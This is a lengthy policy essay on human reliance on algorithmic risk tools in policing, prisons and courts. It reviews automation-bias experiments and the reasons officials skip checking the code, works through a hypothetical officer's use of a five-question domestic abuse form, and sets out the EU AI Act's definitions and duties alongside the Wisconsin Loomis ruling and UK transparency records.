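The tool was a statistical model that drew on many administrative records, so it was more complex than a simple checklist. The workers' success shows that people can catch a tool's mistakes without being able to follow its calculation, though it doesn't show that users of simpler tools would do as well.

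### Explanations and harmful reliance

An explanation may help people find an algorithm's errors and also make them more willing to accept its advice. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, published in 2026, describes an experiment in which Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They asked 200 people online whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI's estimate up or down. The researchers set the AI to be right half the time.

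A "negative consultation" meant giving up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and a "positive consultation" meant replacing a wrong answer with the AI's correct one. On average, each person made 1.0 negative and 0.6 positive consultations, so the AI's advice made their answers slightly less accurate overall.

People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes. When the researchers controlled for these attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful changes, but the association with more harmful changes was larger overall. Explanations had no detectable benefit for helpful changes through any of these perceptions.

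An explanation could plausibly backfire in this way, but only the explanations were randomly assigned. The other steps are correlations among answers that people gave after finishing the task. Someone who had just followed the AI several times might rate it as competent to justify following it. The direct correlation between receiving an explanation and making harmful changes was only 0.105, small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 200. So the experiment doesn't establish that explanations caused more harm.

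The route-planning experiment gives stronger evidence on this point because people randomly assigned to receive explanations followed more wrong recommendations. However, it included only four wrong recommendations, and the explanations omitted the exact location of the disruption, which people needed to check. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* suggests that details such as "accident" or "snowfall" may have drawn attention away from the map. The visible weights in the New York apartment experiments may have had a similar effect.

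Matschak and colleagues found that harmful changes were linked about as closely to holding the AI responsible as to trusting it. An official can therefore check too little even without much confidence in a tool, for instance because they think the headquarters that bought it will answer for its mistakes.

### From a simple look to a missed error

The worry about simple tools is that users feel they understand a tool because it looks simple, and so trust it, and that this trust leads them to check less and let errors through. Each of these steps could be true or false independently of the others.

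| Link | What would confirm it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Looks simple → feels understood | Officers with a plain screen rate their understanding higher than officers who can see that there are hidden rules, but predict the results no better | Indirect, mostly from experiments on household devices and loan decisions |
| Feels understood → trusted | When a test lowers officers' sense of understanding, their trust in the same form falls too | Mixed: a strong correlation for car prices, the opposite for sales forecasts in Cologne |
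| Trusted → checked less | With equal workloads, more trusting officers open fewer of the answers that could change the colour | Hardly tested, because researchers mostly record decisions and not what people inspect |
| Checked less → errors pass | Planted errors survive more often in answers that officers did not open | Plausible from the flight simulation, but untested on risk forms |

The last link needs testing, though it may seem obvious, because even thorough checking misses some errors. If the victim never mentioned the knife, an officer can compare every answer with the notes and find nothing wrong.

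The link between feeling one understands a tool and trusting it seems the most doubtful. In both the Cologne experiment and the UK police interviews, people who knew more about a tool trusted it less. The link might hold only when people have a general sense of understanding and haven't seen anything specific to object to. That could well describe an officer who knows a tool's questions but not the points given for each answer.

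Even if every link is real, the effect of the whole chain could be small, because each link passes on only part of the effect of the one before. The car-price experiment can be used to estimate the size roughly. Its estimates were about 0.19 from explanations to perceived transparency, 0.80 from perceived transparency to trust, and 0.27 from trust to harmful changes, where 0 would mean no relationship. Multiplying them gives 0.04. The experiment tested explanations rather than apparent simplicity, so the figure for risk forms could be larger or smaller, but researchers would need a large sample to detect an effect close to 0.04.

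Simplicity could also increase checking. If people decide what to check partly by how long checking takes, they should check a short form more than DyRiAS.

### Reliability and workload

A rival view is that complacency depends on how steadily a system seems to work and how busy its users are, not on how simple it appears. The 1993 flight simulation supports this fairly directly. People noticed failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, and much less well when they also had to fly the aircraft with a program whose reliability never changed. This didn't require them to think they understood the program.

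On this account, Spanish officers responsible for more than 100 victims each would be at risk of complacency, whether they found VioGén easy or difficult. The Swiss threat-management specialists might be at less risk if they had more time for each case, even though they called their tools easy to follow.

Workload can't be the whole cause, however. The route-planning participants were asked to decide as quickly as possible, but they had no second task or time limit, and they still followed almost half of the wrong recommendations. Whether the system explained its advice also affected how many they followed, although the task was the same. The way a system presents its advice can evidently matter even when people aren't busy. This isn't evidence about simplicity, since the version with an explanation was, if anything, more complicated.

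An experiment could test both views. Officers would process forms with planted errors, either in a quiet room or while answering radio calls. Half would see the plain form, and half would see one with a notice that the program also applied rules combining several answers. The results and the planted errors would be the same in both versions. The invented percentages below show what share of the errors officers might miss if each view were right.

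| | Plain form, quiet | Complex form, quiet | Plain form, busy | Complex form, busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only workload matters | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Simplicity always adds to the risk | 30% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Simplicity matters only under pressure | 20% | 20% | 70% | 50% |

Simplicity seems most likely to matter in the way the last row describes. Officers with enough time can check everything, but those without it have to choose what to skip, and might skip the form that looks too simple to go wrong. An experiment without time pressure would then find no effect of simplicity, and could wrongly reassure a police force whose officers are usually busy.

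The two views also suggest different remedies. If false confidence is the problem, asking officers to predict the form's results could make them more careful. If the problem is that the form never seems to fail, officers need to see failures. A supervisor could occasionally add a training case with a known error and tell the officer afterwards whether they had caught it. With enough such cases, the force could also measure how well its officers check the form's results.

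## Reasons for not asking about the code, and whether they are good ones

An official who never asks about a risk tool's code may have better uses for the time. Swiss officials saw no need to know the programming, but the researchers who reported this published little about why. There are at least six possible reasons. Most of them excuse a police officer from reading the code, but not from knowing how often the tool is wrong.

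### Explanations take time

People rarely want explanations from everyday software. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks about low-cost "intelligent" programs. The participants wanted an explanation in only 7% of entries. Gregor and Benbasat, in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed studies of more specialised systems and concluded that explanations matter when users notice something odd, want to learn, or need a particular fact to solve a problem. If getting an explanation takes too much effort, users do without.

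This can be a sensible use of effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the correct exit 80% of the time, and for some participants it also highlighted its route. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. A written list of steps ("left, up, right") was harder to compare with the maze and didn't help. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers.

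People do check when checking is easy and worthwhile. In a maze, they can check a route against the walls, but a domestic abuse form has nothing comparable. The points behind a wrong green result look the same as the points behind a correct one. To make checking easier, a police force would do better to show the officer's notes beside each answer than to show the code.

The argument that staff lack time doesn't hold for errors that look plausible, because people who check only surprising results will miss those errors. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants chose first, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. They spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them.

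The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, and 87% of the people who should have seen it missed it. In all of these cases the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. The researchers admit they hid the instruction too well. Skimming did little harm in this experiment, since people who made their final choice in under two seconds were right at least as often as those who took longer.

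Questioning a tool only when its result is surprising could do more harm with a risk form. Suppose an officer's own impression of whether a case is serious is wrong 20% of the time, and so is the form. If the errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 4% of cases. When only one is wrong, the disagreement gives the officer a reason to look again. But the same officer also fills in the form, so a knife the officer missed would be missing from the form too. When both judgements depend on the same incomplete account, the share of cases in which both are wrong and nothing prompts a second look could be much closer to 20%.

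*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026), a position paper without new data, suggests that people ask themselves whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. They can misjudge all three. For example, someone who has used a system for weeks may skip an explanation because they believe they already understand it.

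Officials might also have answered differently if an interviewer had offered them a specific explanation. According to *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), people who are asked whether they want a particular explanation tend to say yes, because there seems to be no downside. Open questions tend to understate demand, since people have to imagine what they might have wanted. A Swiss official who saw no need to understand the programming might still have gladly accepted a one-page guide to the scoring, and then never used it.

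### Experts have already checked it

A respectable philosophical argument supports officials who trust a tool's makers. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that people can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence themselves, if they have good reason to think someone else has it. Nobody has the time or training to check everything, and anyone who tried would end up with cruder beliefs. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

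Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. If physicists can accept this, a police officer can presumably rely on a statistician. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) observes that in everyday life we ask people we trust for fewer explanations.

But Hardwig's argument holds only if the chain of trust ends with someone who has the evidence. An officer may trust headquarters, which trusts the vendor, which trusts a consultant who chose the points years ago. If none of them has compared the tool's predictions with what happened later, nobody in the chain knows whether it works.

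Hardwig also allows a layperson to doubt an expert who has an interest in the outcome. A company testing a tool it sells has such an interest, and at the time of the Swiss interviews only the developers had evaluated most of the tools. Their results could still be right, but an officer has less reason to believe them than if an outsider had found the same.

An officer can judge whether to trust a risk tool without understanding the statistics. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when experts disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise such as credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. For a risk tool, the track record seems the most useful. Anyone can understand a count of how many people in the green band went on to hurt someone, if such a count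 exists. Agreement can mislead, because ten police forces may have adopted a tool on the basis of the same study.

Officers also have some expertise of their own. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén defends the ideal that experts should judge the evidence for themselves. An officer knows little about regression but is often the person best informed about the woman they have just interviewed. If the officer defers to the form and a judge then defers to the officer, the judge may think two sources agree when there is only one.

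### The code is the wrong thing to know

Even people who want more openness can doubt that officials need the code. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that technical disclosure about government machine learning mostly empowers AI experts from private companies, who become unaccountable intermediaries because officials and the public can't follow what is disclosed.

Pamuk also criticizes a simpler kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which states what would have to change for the result to be different, such as "With a weapon threat, this case would have been amber." It is easy to follow, but the officer cannot learn from it how reliable the procedure is.

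A simple tool's code is much easier to follow than a machine-learning system's, so Pamuk's point about experts applies less to it. The point about reliability still applies, even if an officer is good at reading code.

The usual reply is that people must be able to inspect anything that affects someone's liberty or safety. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that such decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start. One good reason to require this is that accuracy figures are averages and can hide a fault that affects only a few people.

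Suppose the form's program counts a blank answer as "no". Among 1,000 cases, 20 have a blank for the weapon question, and in 10 of those a correct answer would have moved the case to a higher band. A fault in 1% of cases would barely change the results of a validation study, but ten women would get less protection than they should. A programmer reading the code could find the mistake in a few minutes.

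*Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* argues that opacity can make police and courts less trustworthy even when a tool is fair and more accurate than people. It holds that an institution is fully trustworthy only if it gives those who depend on it adequate reason to believe that it is competent and responsive to their needs. It also counts a tool as opaque if people can't easily understand what part its result played in a decision. By that definition, even a paper checklist is opaque to a victim who never learns that the police used one.

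These are strong arguments for letting someone inspect the code, but that person need not be the officer. Officers do no harm by not asking, as long as somebody competent does.

### The tool only advises

Swiss officials unanimously said that no measure rested on a tool's result alone. If a person makes the decision, they might reasonably treat the score like a colleague's opinion and not expect a technical explanation of it. This argument is strongest when the official has plenty of other information. Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania, for example, resisted wrong scores after speaking to the callers themselves.

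This reason is weak when the score effectively decides what the police do. In Spain, each VioGén level brings compulsory police measures. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, a Spanish legal article on VioGén and RisCanvi, writes that the result automatically determines what the police do. "Automatically" is a little strong because officers can raise the level, but the program's level applies if they do nothing. The Swiss triage tool can also settle a case by default.

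An authority can test whether its tool only advises by asking what would happen to a case if the official did nothing after seeing the result. If a measure would follow or the case would close, the tool does more than advise.

The argument also has a problem even where the official does make the decision. If human judgement is the safeguard, the official has to know when to use it. An officer can ask a colleague how sure they are and whether they saw the bruises themselves, but can't question a green band this way, so the officer needs to have learned beforehand how reliable the band is.

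### The score takes the blame

Some officials may prefer not to look closely at the program because following its score protects them from blame. Martínez Cristóbal calls this "defensive digital administration". An official who contradicts the program has to justify the decision in writing and takes the blame alone if somebody gets hurt, while one who follows it can attribute the same harm to a failure of the protocol or a statistical error.

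Following the score is the safer choice for an official who wants to keep the job. Suppose a prison official thinks 20 prisoners with high scores could safely have weekend leave, and is right about 19 of them. If all 20 go, one will commit a new offence, and the official's signature will be on the permit. Nobody will hear about the other 19. If the official keeps all 20 inside, there will be no offence, and nobody will ever know which 19 stayed inside needlessly.

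The same motive could discourage questions. An officer who has learned that one in twenty green cases ends in another assault can't say afterwards that they didn't know. Beretta and Rinzivillo also expect people to avoid information about risks and failures if they think it will upset them.

It is unclear how common this is. Martínez Cristóbal analysed laws, audits and earlier research but did not interview officials. The interviews in Wisconsin and England don't settle the question either.

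VioGén is also an awkward example of fear of blame. The article describes a hypothetical official who lowers an abuser's alert level and is blamed when he attacks again, but it also notes that officers using VioGén can only raise the level. Officers who feared blame should therefore raise it often, since too much protection rarely causes a scandal. An old figure shows that they changed about 5% of results, which suggests either that they weren't very afraid or that the extra paperwork and the shortage of staff mattered more.

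Fear of blame may explain why an official doesn't ask about the code, but it doesn't justify the silence, which protects the official and can harm the prisoner or the victim. Authorities could reduce this fear by judging an official who overrides a score on what they knew at the time, whatever happened later. They could also ask for reasons when an official follows a score in a doubtful case, so that officials have to justify agreeing as well as overriding.

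### It is only a form

People don't ask for the code of something they don't regard as an algorithm, and many American legal professionals did not recognise their own tools as algorithms. Not asking is reasonable when the tool is a paper form with no code behind it. An officer who ticks ODARA's 13 boxes and adds them up can see the whole calculation.

The reason stops being good when the software does something more between the answers and the result. VioGén can raise a woman's risk level because a separate calculation detects signs of lethal danger, and DyRiAS applies at least 50 rules that users don't see. Both look like forms on the screen. Officers can check whether their own tool does something similar by trying to work out a result by hand from the information they've been given. If they can't, they could ask what is missing.

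Calling a tool "only a form" can also stop people asking questions that have nothing to do with software, such as how the points were chosen. Points chosen on a hunch are no more accurate on a paper form.

### What an officer needs to know

The code for the five-question form shows which answers could change the colour. A competent user also needs to know how often each band is wrong, which cases the form doesn't suit, and when to override it, and the code doesn't show any of these.

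Officers don't have to memorise the points, because the screen could show them which answers would change the colour if corrected. Pamuk criticises counterfactuals of this kind, but here the counterfactual would help officers decide what to check, and it would be only part of what they know. It may also work better than showing every weight, since people in the apartment experiments were worse at correcting a large error when they could see the weights. Officers could misuse the hint to get the colour they want, as some Catalan prison staff adjust answers to "compensate" for others. A record of changed answers would help supervisors notice this.

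How often a band is wrong has to come from validation. Suppose researchers followed 1,000 cases for a year.

| Band | Cases | Cases with a new assault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Amber | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| Red | 100 | 40 | 40% |

An officer who has seen this table knows that green doesn't mean safe, since about a quarter of the cases with a new assault (30 of 115) were green. The officer also knows that most people in the red band did not attack again within the year.

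A single accuracy figure can't replace such a table. In the Catalan experiment, RisCanvi's prediction of violent reoffending scored 0.72 on a measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk. According to Martínez Cristóbal, a 2024 audit by the company Dribia Data Research found that RisCanvi's full assessment missed about 72% of the prisoners who were a risk for violent reoffending. The matching 72s are a coincidence. A tool can rank people fairly well and still miss most of the dangerous ones if it labels only the very highest scores "high", and the authority had deliberately set RisCanvi to raise few false alarms. Prison staff who knew only the 0.72 figure would trust a low result far too much.

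Officers also need to know who was included in the validation study. ODARA was less accurate for a group of mostly Indigenous men in Saskatchewan than in its developers' own study, and an officer could not tell this from the form.

The fourth requirement is a clear rule for overrides. As in Spain, an officer who overrides the form should have to cite a specific fact that it doesn't cover. Officers who merely think the form gives weapons too few points can write to headquarters.

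### An officer and a green result

Suppose an officer named Brandt visits a woman whose former partner has kicked in her front door. The couple separated a month ago, and the former partner drinks heavily. Brandt answers "yes" to recent separation and substance misuse, and "no" to the other three questions. The total is 3, which makes the case green. Brandt's force gives the woman a leaflet in a green case and a visit within two days in an amber one.

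If Brandt read the code, she would find five numbers and two cut-offs. She would see that the program had added correctly and that the case was one point short of amber. She would have no reason to think the result was wrong, so the woman would still get the leaflet.

Now suppose Brandt has never seen the code but has had an hour's training on the four points. She knows that any of the three "no" answers could change the colour, so she goes back to them. The woman confirms that there was no weapon and no court order. The "no" for an earlier assault came from the police database, which holds no foreign records, and the man moved from abroad five months ago. When Brandt asks about earlier violence, the woman says she would rather not talk about it.

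Brandt can't honestly tick "yes", but she now knows that "no" here means "unknown" and that a "yes" would bring the total to 6. She also remembers that the validation study covered only men with at least two years of local records, so the 5% figure for green cases doesn't apply to this man. The woman then mentions that he has twice waited outside her new workplace. The form has no question about following someone, so this meets the force's rule for an override. Brandt raises the case to amber and writes down why. A colleague visits two days later.

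The same training can stop a bad override. The following week, a man with an earlier assault and a drinking problem scores 4, which is amber. He is calm and apologetic at the door, and Brandt's partner wants to lower the case to green. Brandt keeps it at amber because the 15% figure for that category presumably already includes plenty of men who were polite to the police, so his manners add little information to the score.

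All of this would fit on one page if somebody has done the validation. If nobody has, the page should show "unknown" next to each band, which is also useful to know before relying on a colour.

### Who should read the code

Auditors should inspect the code on everyone's behalf. They would hardly need to read the code for the five-question form, because they could enter all 32 possible sets of answers and check the colours against the published points. If blank answers are allowed, there are 243 sets, which a computer could still test in a moment. A tool as long as DyRiAS has far too many combinations to test, so auditors have to read its rules.

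They also need the manuals, the history of changes to the software, records of what happened to the people assessed, and a log of overrides. For example, Martínez Cristóbal reports that the RisCanvi audit found outdated, fragile code, no up-to-date manuals and no version control, which is a system for recording every change to a program. Without it, it can be impossible to establish which version scored a prisoner on a particular day. Prison staff could have used the tool for years without discovering these problems. The audit also needed outcome data to produce its figures on missed prisoners, which could not be worked out from the code alone.

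Auditors should be independent of both the vendor and the authority that bought the tool. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* similarly notes that a city can have a separate agency investigate police misconduct to avoid conflicts of interest. Auditors also have to publish results that ordinary people can understand, or they will become the kind of intermediaries Pamuk warns about. Pamuk wants governments to justify a whole system publicly, including how it distributes benefits and burdens. For a domestic abuse form, that would mean explaining why the force accepts 30 missed assaults in 600 green cases, and what it would take to miss fewer.

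A judge seldom needs the code, but does need the completed form, the meaning of the band, its error rate, and a note of whether anyone changed the result. If the parties dispute the calculation, the judge should be able to have an expert examine it.

Defence experts need more detail because they are checking one person's result. They need every answer entered, its source, the version of the software used that day, and a way to rerun it with corrected answers. When Eric Loomis appealed against a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin, he objected that the method behind his COMPAS score was a trade secret. An expert could examine the software under a duty of confidentiality, which would protect most of what a company can reasonably want to keep secret.

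In domestic abuse cases, the person harmed by a wrong score is often the victim, who has no defence expert. A woman whose score was too low, or her lawyer, should also be able to see the answers and have someone check the calculation, preferably while her level of protection can still be changed.

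## What the law requires users to understand

European Union law will require police forces and courts to have some risk tools overseen by people who can understand the tools' limits, but those people won't need to understand the code. This requirement covers only "AI systems", and a short checklist may be too simple to count as one. The requirement doesn't apply yet, and it won't bind Swiss authorities using their tools in Switzerland.

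### Is a checklist an AI system?

The *EU AI Act* (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. A system can meet this definition whether or not it keeps learning after its release.

Most of this definition excludes very little. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a program has enough autonomy if it produces a result by itself from answers that a person typed in. The word "infers" is harder to apply. The Act's introductory text excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", but includes machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which a program draws conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded.

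A checklist that an officer adds up on paper is outside the definition because it doesn't use a machine. The five-question domestic abuse form is probably outside it too, even when it runs as software, if people chose the points. The guidelines call this basic data processing, which means following fixed rules set by people without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of the system's life.

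The words "at any stage" mean that the guidelines cover how a system was built as well as how it runs. If a statistician had arrived at the same five numbers by fitting a regression to old cases, the form's code would be identical, but its rules would no longer come solely from people.

It is unclear whether a regression makes the form an AI system, partly because the key sentence in the guidelines is badly worded. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The sentence could exclude regression itself, or only programs that make such calculations faster. The guidelines' reasoning favours excluding regression, since they treat many years of use as a sign of basic data processing. But their examples, such as software that speeds up weather simulations, favour the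 narrower exclusion. A regression trained on old case files that show which men attacked again also matches the guidelines' description of supervised learning, a standard kind of machine learning.

DyRiAS, with its 50 or so interacting rules, is just as hard to classify. People wrote all the rules, which suggests that it falls outside the definition of AI. But the guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, because they encoded doctors' knowledge and drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. That description fits DyRiAS fairly well, with 39 answers in place of the symptoms. The guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ.

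| Tool | AI system? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Five questions on paper | No | No machine |
| The same in software, with points that people chose | Probably not | Fixed human rules |
| The same, with points from a regression | Unclear | Learned from data, but by an old and basic method |
| About 50 interacting rules that experts wrote | Unclear | Resembles both fixed rules and an expert system |
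| A points table that a machine-learning program chose | Probably | Learned from data during development |

The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI aren't binding, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. VioGén could still count as AI even though the Spanish ministry says it doesn't use machine learning, because knowledge-based systems can also qualify and VioGén's designers took its weights from a statistical model.

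### When a tool counts as high-risk

The Act's main duties apply to AI systems whose uses are on a "high-risk" list. The list includes assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime and, in most circumstances, the risk that a particular person will offend or reoffend. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, call domestic violence risk assessment a "classic example". The guidelines cover tools for police, prosecutors, probation services, prisons and criminal courts. Burglary forecasts like those of PRECOBS are not on the list, because they assess places rather than people.

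Under the draft, a use can be on the list even if the tool only advises an official, and a provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring a human to make the decision. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, such as checking whether a probation officer has completed every field of a form. But it never exempts profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The draft treats domestic violence scores as profiling.

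The draft also describes the danger in the missed-weapon example. If a tool underestimates the risk and the police rely on it too much, they may withhold protection from a victim.

If an EU prison service used a triage tool like FaST, the tool would be harder to classify. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. A provider could argue that the tool measures only the need for further assessment and so isn't on the list, but a court might be sceptical because the tool gives points for earlier convictions.

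### Duties for high-risk tools

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must give the system's expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. This comes close to what an officer needs to know about a risk form. However, a provider might satisfy the article with one overall accuracy figure instead of a rate for each risk band.

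Article 14 deals with human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation"

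"Enables" is weaker than it may sound, because a provider can give officers everything they need to understand a tool without anyone checking whether they do. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Awareness may not prevent the bias, because people can rely on a system too much while believing that they don't, as in the route-planning experiment. A police force could show every officer a slide about automation bias and still have officers who miss the same errors.

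If VioGén is a high-risk AI system, Spain's rule that officers can raise its risk levels but not lower them seems to conflict with the override provision in Article 14. The ministry could reply that the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and that a one-way rule is appropriate when a mistake could lead to a woman's death.

Under Article 26, an authority that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article requires no exam and no minimum number of training hours. It also allows a force to assign oversight to a specialist at headquarters, and the officer who fills in the form at the victim's home might then receive much less training.

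A separate duty on AI literacy covers staff who work with any AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. Providers and users originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a "sufficient" level of literacy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, weakened this duty in July. Providers and users must now support the development of staff literacy, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

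Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an authority bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other laws restrict this. A woman could learn that the police gave her a leaflet because of a green result. It is less certain that they would have to tell her that a "yes" answer about earlier assaults would have made the result amber.

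None of these articles requires an official to read code, but Article 74 lets supervisory authorities demand a high-risk system's source code when documents and tests aren't enough to establish whether it complies.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties for police and justice tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

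The Act generally covers tools already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change, and FEDIL's *AI Act update*, a summary from Luxembourg's industry federation, gives the final deadline as 2 August 2030. A police force that introduces a high-risk tool in early 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it for more than three years before these duties apply.

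### Written warnings in Wisconsin

American courts had to decide what users should know about risk scores well before the EU did. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing even though its developer kept the scoring method secret.

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS bars for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending, all showing a high risk. The judge mentioned the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation.

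Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the program weighed its factors. The court in effect entitled him to know the inputs but not the scoring rule, replying that he could at least check the report's 21 questions and answers, such as how many times the police had arrested him.

The court barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any report that includes a COMPAS score must carry written warnings.

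| What the warning tells a judge | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The company has kept the weights and the scoring method secret | Which answers affected this score most |
| Scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals | How many people in the group reoffend |
| Some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk | How large any difference is, and what to do about it |
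| Nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and tools need regular updating | How accurate the tool was elsewhere |
| The developers made it for prison and probation services, not for sentencing | How that affects its use in this case |

The court had some of the missing figures. Its opinion cites studies that put COMPAS's accuracy between 0.50 and 0.73, apparently on the same scale as ODARA's 0.77. A judge who knew that range would have a much better idea of how far to trust a COMPAS bar chart than one who had read only that the tool needs monitoring. The opinion also quotes the corrections department's expectation that staff will disagree with a score in about 10% of cases, but, like the 5% in Spain, this figure doesn't help staff identify which scores they should disagree with.

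The warnings also can't ensure that judges follow the limits. The sentencing judge said that the score had only reinforced his other findings and that he would have given the same sentence without it. The Supreme Court accepted this, and it may be true, but nobody had recorded what sentence he had in mind before he saw the score.

Unlike most of the officials in the interview studies, the Supreme Court justices did ask how the tool worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly questioned both sides' lawyers about this and received few answers. She called the court's lack of understanding "a significant problem". The company had offered to submit a brief, but her colleagues refused it. Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered its score. This would have shown whether they understood the warnings, which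 printing the warnings alone can't do.

### Transparency records in the UK

The UK has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, on which public bodies describe what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff use its results. It covers tools with a significant influence on decisions that affect the public, so a simple scoring program can qualify even if it isn't AI. In 2024 the government made the records compulsory for central government but not for local police forces. Hampshire and Thames Valley police had already published a record for DARAT, a domestic abuse risk tool, in an earlier pilot. Other forces could choose not to publish, so a force without a record may still have such a tool.

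### The same score under different rules

The EU's definition can have the odd result that two identical forms carry different legal duties. Suppose officers in one EU police force chose the points for the five-question form in a meeting, while another force used a machine-learning program that happened to choose the same points. Both forms give a woman 3 points and a green result, and both forces hand her a leaflet. Once the high-risk duties apply, the second force will probably need instructions that state the form's accuracy, trained people to oversee it, and an explanation for the woman if she asks and qualifies for one. The first force will probably need none of these under the AI Act, although there is less evidence for its points.

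The case for leaving simple tools out of the Act is that anyone can read five numbers and two cut-offs, and that covering every spreadsheet would create a lot of paperwork. But even with a tool this simple, the first force may never have checked how many women with green results were attacked again.

The first force must still follow data protection law, which covers the woman's personal data however the form calculates its result. But the EU's special restrictions on automated decisions mainly concern decisions a machine makes alone, so the force may avoid them by having an officer approve every green result.

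Legislators could close the gap by basing a few of the duties on a tool's use rather than its technique, as the British standard does. For a five-question form, these duties could be limited to publishing the points, following up the cases and teaching officers what the colours mean.
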